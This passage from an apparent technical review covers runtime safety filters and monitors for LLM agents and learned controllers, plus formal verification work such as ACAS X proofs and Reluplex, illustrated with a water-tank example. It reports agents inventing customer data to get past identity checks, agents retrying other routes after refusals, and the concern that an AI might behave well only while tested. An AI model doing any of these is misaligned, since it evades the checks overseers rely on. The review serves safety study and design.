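*Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a program that checks each action an agent proposes before it runs. If the agent proposes a text-search command, for example, the program looks up which options the installed version of the tool accepts and refuses the command if it uses an option that version doesn't accept. Such a program can score perfectly on safety by refusing everything, so the paper also measures the share of actions that are both admitted and correct. The paper treats a needless refusal as recoverable, since the agent can try again. That is reasonable for a text search, but a program that kept refusing to open the tank's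 inlet could let the tank run low within minutes.

*ProbGuard* estimates risk instead. It sorts recorded runs into a small number of situations, counts how often each situation leads to each of the others, and calculates the chance that the current run will stay safe. If that chance falls below a threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its instructions. The researchers tried both responses with GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, on simulated household tasks.

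| Monitor | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warns the agent below a 90% chance of staying safe | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stops the agent below 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stops the agent below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stops the agent below 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stops the agent below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |

The warning cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37%. The warned agent completed 47.7% of its tasks, which was 80.4% as many as the unmonitored agent completed. The review by Dantas and colleagues reports the same reduction in unsafe behaviour but mistakenly gives 80.4% as the completion rate. Warning the agent still worked much better than stopping it, since the mildest stopping rule led to about the same number of completed tasks but twice as much unsafe behaviour.

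*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that serve airline and retail customers in a simulation. The rules required an agent to verify a customer's identity, get explicit consent before irreversible changes, and never invent data such as customer numbers. A language model checked each proposed action and could send it back for revision up to three times. This verifier did best with GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks, where it blocked 94.1% of the actions that broke a rule. Yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and without a violation (the safe success rate).

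The published averages don't support Dantas and colleagues' summary of this result, "Enforcement reduces SSR" (safe success rate). The rate was already between 0 and 2.6% without a verifier, and it was between 0 and 5.3% with one. The agents completed only 5 to 29% of tasks, safely or not, and most of those completions broke a rule. Blocking therefore did not cause the low rate, but it did little to raise it and used two to nearly three times as much computing, measured in text processed.

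Inventing customer data was the most common violation. In one retail task without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to give identifying details. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated database accepted the entry. A verifier that reads only the text of a command has trouble telling an invented identifier from a real one. Sah and colleagues propose ordinary software that rejects any identifier that did not appear earlier in the session.

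Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of both findings as "Very Low". Each comes from one study in narrow simulated settings. Sah's two models are also small, with 9 and 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may recover better from a refusal. The review also describes Agent-C, a system that steers a model towards a permitted action while the model is still writing its command. Agent-C raised GPT-5's compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% and its score for useful work from 66.1% to 70.6%. This suggests that a filter should offer an agent an acceptable alternative where it can, instead of only refusing.

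### Why safe steps can make an unsafe plan

*ProbGuard* gives the example of a household robot cooking dinner. Turning on the stove is safe, and so is going to the front door to fetch a parcel. But the robot must not stay out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A filter that checks each action separately would allow both and detect no violation until the ten minutes were up.

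The same can happen at the waterworks. An agent takes the main level sensor out of service to clean it, which the rules allow because the trip still protects the tank. It then puts the trip into test mode, which the rules allow because the controller normally prevents an overflow. If neither rule refers to the other device, the tank now has no overflow protection, and the next ordinary command to open the inlet could flood the pump room.

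Barrier functions, shields and Simplex monitors avoid this problem for the limits they cover. They permit an action only if it leaves the plant in a state from which it can stay safe. If this condition holds after every step, it holds for the whole run, however long. To get the same assurance for an agent, the filter has to check the situation an action would produce as well as the action itself. For the sensors, it would check that at least one working device can still shut the inlet.

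The risk that a filter lets an unsafe action through also grows with the number of attempts. If a filter has an independent 6% chance of missing each unsafe action, an agent that attempts 20 of them has a 71% chance of getting at least one through. Agents that keep looking for another route after a refusal make many attempts, so a filter needs a much lower failure rate per action for a long task than for a single step.

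### What filters cost

The three designs intervene at different points. The table shows the command that reaches the tank's valve if the inlet is already open and the policy outputs the full 0.5 m³/s.

| Level | Barrier function | Shield | Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 0.5 m³/s | 0.5 m³/s | 0.5 m³/s |
| 6 m | 0.3 m³/s | 0.5 m³/s | 0.5 m³/s |
| 8 m | 0.1 m³/s | 0.5 m³/s | 0.5 m³/s |
| 8.2 m | 0.08 m³/s | Shut | 0.5 m³/s |
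| 8.5 m | 0.05 m³/s | Shut | Shut |

The barrier function acts earliest and most gently, but acting early limits how full the waterworks can keep the tank. When customers draw the full 0.3 m³/s, the filter allows an equal inflow only at 6 m or below, so the level cannot stay higher. The waterworks could keep a firefighting reserve above 8 m only while demand was below 0.1 m³/s. A reliable outflow meter would remove this restriction but add another instrument that can fail.

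The second problem is needless interventions, because a learned monitor can raise many false alarms. In simulated driving, *ProbGuard* gave no false alarms on safe runs with a threshold of 30%, but it flagged 75% of them at 50% and all of them at 70%. At the 30% threshold, its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before a violation. A car can't do anything useful in a hundredth of a second, so in some scenarios the designer had to choose between a late warning and false alarms on most or all safe runs.

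Even a tiny false-alarm rate can matter when real danger is rare. If the tank's monitor checks the level every second and switches wrongly once in a million checks, it will do so about every 12 days. If a real emergency happens once in 11 years, operators would see roughly 350 false switches for every justified one and might well turn the monitor off.

A filter also needs a safe fallback. A car can usually stop, and the waterworks can shut the tank's inlet for a few minutes, but an aircraft cannot stop in flight, and level flight is safe only until the aircraft reaches a mountain or a boundary or runs out of fuel. An aircraft flying at 200 m/s straight towards a geofence needs about 2.4 km to turn away in a level 2 g turn, so its filter must act at least that far from the fence. ASTM distinguishes "fail safe" recovery from "fail functional" recovery, in which the system keeps some of its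 ability to operate. An aircraft's fallback usually has to be functional, which makes it more complicated and harder to trust.

Finally, a filter enforces its own specification, including any mistakes in it, as the interlock at Warsaw did. The tank's barrier function has a similar flaw. It permits the full inflow at 4 m, the water level during inspections, so the water could reach the inspectors' platform in 10 seconds. Setting b = 4.5 − L for inspections would reduce the permitted inflow at 4 m to 0.05 m³/s, but only if someone signals to the filter that an inspection has begun.

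## Proving and testing that a controller meets its specification

A safety filter protects the tank only if it works as specified. Engineers can test the filter in many situations or try to prove that it works in every situation. Both methods also apply to a learned controller, but they are harder to use.

A proof about a controller shows that the modelled behaviour satisfies a formula for every starting state in one stated set and every disturbance in another. For the tank, a proof might show that the water never rises above 9 m for any starting level from 2 m to 8 m and any pattern of demand between 0 and 0.3 m³/s. This covers infinitely many cases, most of which nobody would think to test. But it doesn't cover a day when the water starts at 8.6 m, which is outside the stated set, or when a second pipe feeds the tank, which the model doesn't include.

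Fulton and Platzer argue that the set of disturbances should include unlikely ones, since they may still happen on a long drive.

### Enclosing every possible future

Reachability analysis is one way to obtain such a proof. The reachable set contains every state the plant can reach from the permitted starting states. If no state in it breaks the limit, the controller is safe in the model. Schilling notes in *To safe AI control systems in three steps* that computers can find this set exactly only under strong restrictions. Analysis tools therefore calculate a larger set, called an over-approximation, that is certain to contain it.

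Suppose a controller for the tank decides every 10 seconds, the valve acts instantly, and the commanded inflow is

u = 0.15 + 0.5(6 − L)

kept between 0 and 0.5 m³/s. Over 10 seconds, a net inflow of 0.1 m³/s raises the water by 0.1 m, so the next level is L + u − d. The water starts between 5.9 m and 6.1 m, and demand can be anything from 0 to 0.3 m³/s. A simple tool finds the highest possible next level by adding the highest inflow to the highest current level.

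| Time | Levels the water can really reach | Simple over-approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5.90 to 6.10 m | 5.90 to 6.10 m |
| 10 s | 5.80 to 6.20 m | 5.70 to 6.30 m |
| 20 s | 5.75 to 6.25 m | 5.40 to 6.60 m |
| 40 s | 5.71 to 6.29 m | 4.80 to 7.55 m |
| 70 s | 5.70 to 6.30 m | 3.90 to 9.05 m |

After 70 seconds, the tool reports that the water might pass 9 m, although it can never pass 6.3 m. This false alarm occurs because the tool combined high inflow with high water, while the controller commands a high inflow only when the water is low. An over-approximation that stays within the limit proves that the system is safe, but if it crosses the limit, the system may or may not be safe.

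The engineer can tighten the result by cutting the range into pieces 0.1 m wide at every step and calculating each piece separately. The over-approximation then stays between 5.6 m and 6.4 m. About eight pieces are enough for one quantity, but a plant with five quantities, each cut into eight, needs 32,768 pieces. Schilling calls this trade-off between precision and scale the practical challenge of the method.

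### How ACAS X got its rules

One well-documented attempt to prove properties of a controller produced by optimisation comes from airborne collision avoidance. After a series of mid-air collisions in the 1970s, the FAA developed TCAS, a device that issues climb or descend instructions to pilots when another aircraft comes too close. The FAA then began work on a successor, ACAS X.

*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) describes how the designers of the new system, ACAS X, produced its rules. They modelled encounters between aircraft as a Markov decision process. They gave a large negative value to a near collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and a small negative value to each alert. A computer then calculated a score for every possible advisory in a large set of situations and stored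 the scores in a table. In flight, ACAS X looks up the situation in the table and, with some additional rules, chooses the advisory with the best score.

The penalty for each alert keeps the system from interrupting pilots constantly. Because the objective is a weighted sum, the penalty also determines how much danger the system accepts to avoid an interruption. Jeannin and colleagues wanted to find where the table's advice was less safe as a result.

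### When the advice is safe

Jeannin and colleagues could not analyse the ACAS X table directly, because it divides the possible situations into more than 29 million regions. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) estimates that a direct proof would have to cover at least half a trillion cases. Jeannin and colleagues instead proved when each advisory is safe, without using the table, and then compared the table's advice with their results.

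For an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, the model assumes that the pilot responds within a set delay and accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more until the aircraft reaches that rate. The slowest permitted response gives the lowest possible flight path. If the other aircraft always stays below or to the side of the near-collision zone along that path, every stronger response is safe too, so checking one path covers infinitely many. The researchers proved this with KeYmaera X, a program for constructing and checking proofs about systems that combine computer decisions with physical motion.

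The proof led to a test that needs only the aircraft's current positions and speeds. Ten 48-core computers took about eight days to apply it to the 648 billion situations for which the table stores scores.

The strictest version of the test required an advisory to be safe even if ACAS X never changed it. In about 15 billion of the 196 billion situations checked, the table's advice failed although another advisory would have passed. Many of these failures were harmless, because ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later. A second version therefore counted only advice that no later advisory could be sure of correcting. There were between 32 million and 899 million such cases, depending on the assumed delay and acceleration. That is at most 0.14% of the situations, and some of those may be safe too, because the proved conditions are stricter than necessary.

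One case in which ACAS X fails the strict test is easy to check by hand. The other aircraft is 4,000 feet ahead, 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500 feet per minute. The pilot's aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute, and the horizontal gap closes at 200 feet per second. If the pilot does nothing, the aircraft pass in 20 seconds with a vertical gap of about 560 feet. ACAS X advises the pilot not to climb. If the pilot starts to level off immediately and receives no further advice, the vertical gap is only about 30 feet.

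The ACAS X team had independently found this behaviour in simulations and was already correcting it. But the analysis gave the team many other situations to investigate, and the safety conditions can be reused on later versions of the table.

Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification. They checked only the stored situations, but ACAS X also estimates scores for situations between them. They also assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and an intruder that flies in a straight line. Later researchers have relaxed some restrictions; the 2021 study, for example, models both pilots as making independent decisions. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the original proof took hundreds of hours of human work, and presents a way to derive the directly testable form of such conditions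 automatically. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) describes how to carry a proof over to a reformulated model, with ACAS X as an example.

### Neural networks in place of the table

ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system, advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Its lookup table needed more than 2 gigabytes of memory, a lot for certified aircraft computers, so engineers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties of these networks.

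Each network had 300 hidden nodes of a kind called a ReLU, which calculates a weighted sum and outputs either that sum or zero, whichever is larger. A tank policy with two such nodes shows how a proof works:

u = max(0, 4.5 − 0.5L) − max(0, 4 − 0.5L)

This policy keeps the inlet fully open up to a level of 8 m and closes it gradually between 8 m and 9 m. To prove that it commands no inflow at 9 m or above, a tool searches for a counterexample, a level of at least 9 m at which the policy does command inflow. At those levels neither node's sum is positive, so both output zero and no counterexample exists.

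Often the tool cannot determine in advance which nodes output zero, so it has to try both possibilities for each. With 300 nodes, that could mean 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids most of them by tightening the bounds on each node as it goes. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the nodes into cases was often enough for the bounds to settle the rest. None of the general-purpose solvers solved more than three of eight simple test problems within four hours. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

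The properties that mattered for aircraft took much longer.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" gets a good score when the intruder is far away and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst option in similar conditions | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
| The network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead (two properties) | 42 for each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
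| Advice is consistent within a region, such as "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left (four properties) | 1 for each | Proved | 89 hours |
| The network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer | Not given |
| After "weak left" with a large vertical separation, the network advises "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |

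The researchers later decided that one of the two refuted properties was wrong and that the behaviour of the 35 networks was acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. The counterexample to the other property showed a real disagreement between a network and the table that simulations had also found, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

Katz and colleagues also checked whether small changes to a network's inputs could alter its advice. They tested five arbitrarily chosen encounters and found a change that altered the advice in two of them. For the other three, they proved that no change up to the largest size they tested would alter it.

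For speed, Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding error but could not guarantee that it never affected these results.

### From the network to the closed loop

Each ACAS Xu property concerns a single decision, such as the advice for one position of the intruder. Proving them does not show that an aircraft following the advice for a minute would avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with the safe regions for ACAS X to check whether it would.

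The two-node policy for the tank provably commands no inflow when the water is at 9 m or above. But if the valve carries out each command 10 seconds late and nobody draws water, inflow that the policy commanded earlier keeps arriving, and the water peaks at 9.04 m. The closed loop of policy, valve and tank therefore breaks the limit, even though the proof about the network is correct.

To verify the closed loop, a tool encloses all the commands the network could give for the current set of states, puts those commands through the plant's equation, and encloses the resulting states. It repeats this for every decision, and any excess in one enclosure carries over to the next, as it did in the table for the tank. In Schilling's example, a network with 500 hidden units steers a simple vehicle for 10 seconds and makes a decision every 0.2 seconds, so the tool does this 50 times.

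### Verification tools in 2025 and 2026

Developers of these tools compare them in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that seven teams completed that year's competition, which had 16 regular and 9 additional sets of problems. The problems still included the ACAS Xu networks. The rules limited each set to six hours in total, whereas Reluplex had taken 50 hours on one ACAS Xu property.

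The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates upper and lower bounds on the values of a network's nodes. When the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases. It runs on graphics processors and can handle many types of network, including transformers, the type behind most language models. But progress is uneven. The results for a set of image-recognition transformers in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) include at least 14 problems that only one tool solved, in about a second each.

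Kaulen and colleagues still call neural-network verification an open problem. The competition for verification tools tests only single networks, though one entrant, CORA, can also verify closed loops. A tool gains 10 points for a right answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, which discourages guessing. When tools disagree, a tool that reports a violation must supply an input that demonstrates it.

Many of the verification problems involve checking whether small changes to a given input can change a network's answer. For a car's camera, engineers can state the requirement that the answer stay the same, but only for one picture at a time. They have no formula for the requirement that the network detect every pedestrian, so a faster tool would not help them prove it.

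### Searching for a failure

When engineers cannot prove that a controller meets its specification, they can search for a behaviour that violates the formula. This search, called falsification, uses robustness values to identify which simulated runs came closest to violating it.

With the two-node policy and the late valve, the search could start the water at 6 m and vary customer demand. The formula is "the level is always at or below 9 m".

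| Steady demand | Highest level | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m³/s | 8.62 m | 0.38 m |
| 0.1 m³/s | 8.83 m | 0.17 m |
| 0 | 9.04 m | −0.04 m |

The first two runs pass, but the falling values direct the search towards lower demand, and the third run breaks the limit, giving engineers a concrete case to study. Schilling proposes that they falsify a controller, repair it, and repeat until the search finds no more failures, then attempt a proof.

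This search works less well when the margin does not shrink as runs get closer to a failure. Suppose a faulty policy holds the inlet fully open whenever the reading has been exactly 7.31 m for a minute. Runs that miss this condition look equally safe, so their margins cannot guide the search toward it. A search that finds no failures also does not provide a failure rate, because its runs are selected deliberately and do not represent normal operation.

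### What tests show about rare failures

Random tests can give a failure rate, but showing that failures are rare takes a great many tests. Supporting a rate below one in 100,000 hours at 95% confidence, for example, takes about 300,000 hours without a failure. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, and concludes that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That estimate is generous, because a million miles without a failure supports only a rate below about one in 330,000 miles at 95% confidence.

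Even that figure applies only to the conditions of the test. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them. A new software version can also invalidate the test mileage, as Waymo's school-bus recall showed.

Before the work on Reluplex, developers had tested ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if the simulator was realistic and no encounter ended in failure, the result would support only the claim that the failure rate was below one in 500,000. Katz and colleagues considered such testing insufficient because a network can behave differently between the tested points.

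### Proofs for plants without a known model

The tank's equation is simple, but many plants have no accurate equation. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) surveys a few hundred papers on getting proofs from recorded behaviour instead. In indirect methods, engineers use the data to build a model and then verify the controller against it, but it is difficult to work out how far the model differs from the real plant. In direct methods, they derive a guarantee from the recordings without building a model.

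A recording covers only some of a plant's possible behavior, so every direct method needs an assumption about the rest. The survey distinguishes three kinds of guarantee, which would apply to the tank as follows.

| Basis of the guarantee | Example for the tank | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | After 1,000 randomly chosen days without a violation, fewer than 0.3% of days break the limit, with 95% confidence | Future days resemble the recorded ones |
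| A limit on how fast behaviour changes | The water rises at 0.048 m/s at 8 m, and this rate varies by at most 0.01 m/s per metre of level, so it is at most 0.053 m/s at 8.5 m | The engineer knows the limit |
| Known structure | More inflow never leads to a lower level, so a test with the inlet fully open and no demand covers all milder cases | The plant really behaves this way |

The statistical guarantee still allows about one violation a year. The other two guarantees can cover every case, but they rest on assumptions that the recordings alone cannot confirm. For example, if a damaged wall makes the tank narrower above 8.2 m, the water there could rise faster than the second row allows.

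Some direct methods look for a barrier certificate, a function that proves the plant can never get from the starting states to the unsafe ones. It is similar to the barrier functions used in safety filters. The tool does not need to divide the states into small pieces, which helps with plants that have many state variables. But if it finds no certificate, the engineer still does not know whether the plant is safe.

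### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend proofs of this kind to AI systems in general. They call the approach "guaranteed safe AI", and it has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. For the tank, this is the equation, the range of demand and the valve's delay.
- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, such as a level that never exceeds 9 m.
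- A verifier supplies a proof that people can check, or another quantitative guarantee, that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and their co-authors argue mainly that testing cannot provide enough confidence in very capable systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. An advanced AI might also recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. They compare this with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. Engineers with a better theory of structures have since brought failures below 0.4% per decade.

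Dalrymple also directs a programme based on these ideas at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes a plan to build a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI operate only within agreed limits. Advanced AI models would help experts write the world model and the specification, and would then search for a proof. A separate, formally verified program would check the proof and reject it if it were faulty, so people would not have to trust the AI that found it.

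The programme had launched by the time of this 2024 plan. It would fund theory first and then early work on applications, so that users' needs could shape the tools. ARIA expected to give the machine-learning work to a single research organisation. That work aimed to produce a learned controller that beats uncertified ones in simulation and has provable safety bounds, and then to use it in a real operation. Possible applications included electricity grids, supply chains and mobile networks.

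### Objections and replies

Critics can point out that any world model is incomplete. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model does not have to be exact, because it can allow for more behaviour than the world contains, or the verifier can use several models at once. This deals with uncertain quantities, so an engineer who is unsure of the tank's peak demand can prove safety for a wider range. But a wider range does not help if the engineer forgot to include a second pipe in the model.

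More cautious assumptions make a specification harder to meet. When Jeannin and colleagues allowed pilots more freedom to accelerate before responding, the number of situations in which no advisory passed the strict test rose from 11.0 billion to 13.5 billion at the longest delay, even though the aircraft had not become more dangerous. If a world model allows other drivers to do anything at all, no car passes, so Responsibility-Sensitive Safety guarantees only that a car does not cause a crash.

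Harm is also hard to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that neither "harm" nor "cause" is easy to define in general, and suggest defining them for particular settings or using several specifications together. ARIA's programme aims to give experts who are not mathematicians a tool for writing and refining specifications. This is promising for an electricity grid, where operators already work with numerical limits, but much less so for an AI assistant that can take on almost any task. Even in narrow settings, formulas are easy to get wrong, and a valid proof of the wrong formula still passes the proof checker.

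The third objection is that proofs scale poorly. Reluplex failed to settle some questions about networks with 300 hidden nodes, and today's largest models have billions of weights. Dalrymple replies that AI can take over the search for proofs and that developers can train networks to be easier to verify. The approach also allows weaker guarantees, such as an upper bound on the probability of harm or, in some cases, an estimate that becomes correct as computing time increases. Such an estimate is less useful to an operator, who must decide after a finite calculation and may not know how far off the estimate still is.

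Engineers can avoid much of the scaling problem by proving a small filter safe instead of the network behind it. But a filter for a general-purpose AI would need a specification and a world model for everything the AI might do, so the first two objections still fully apply.
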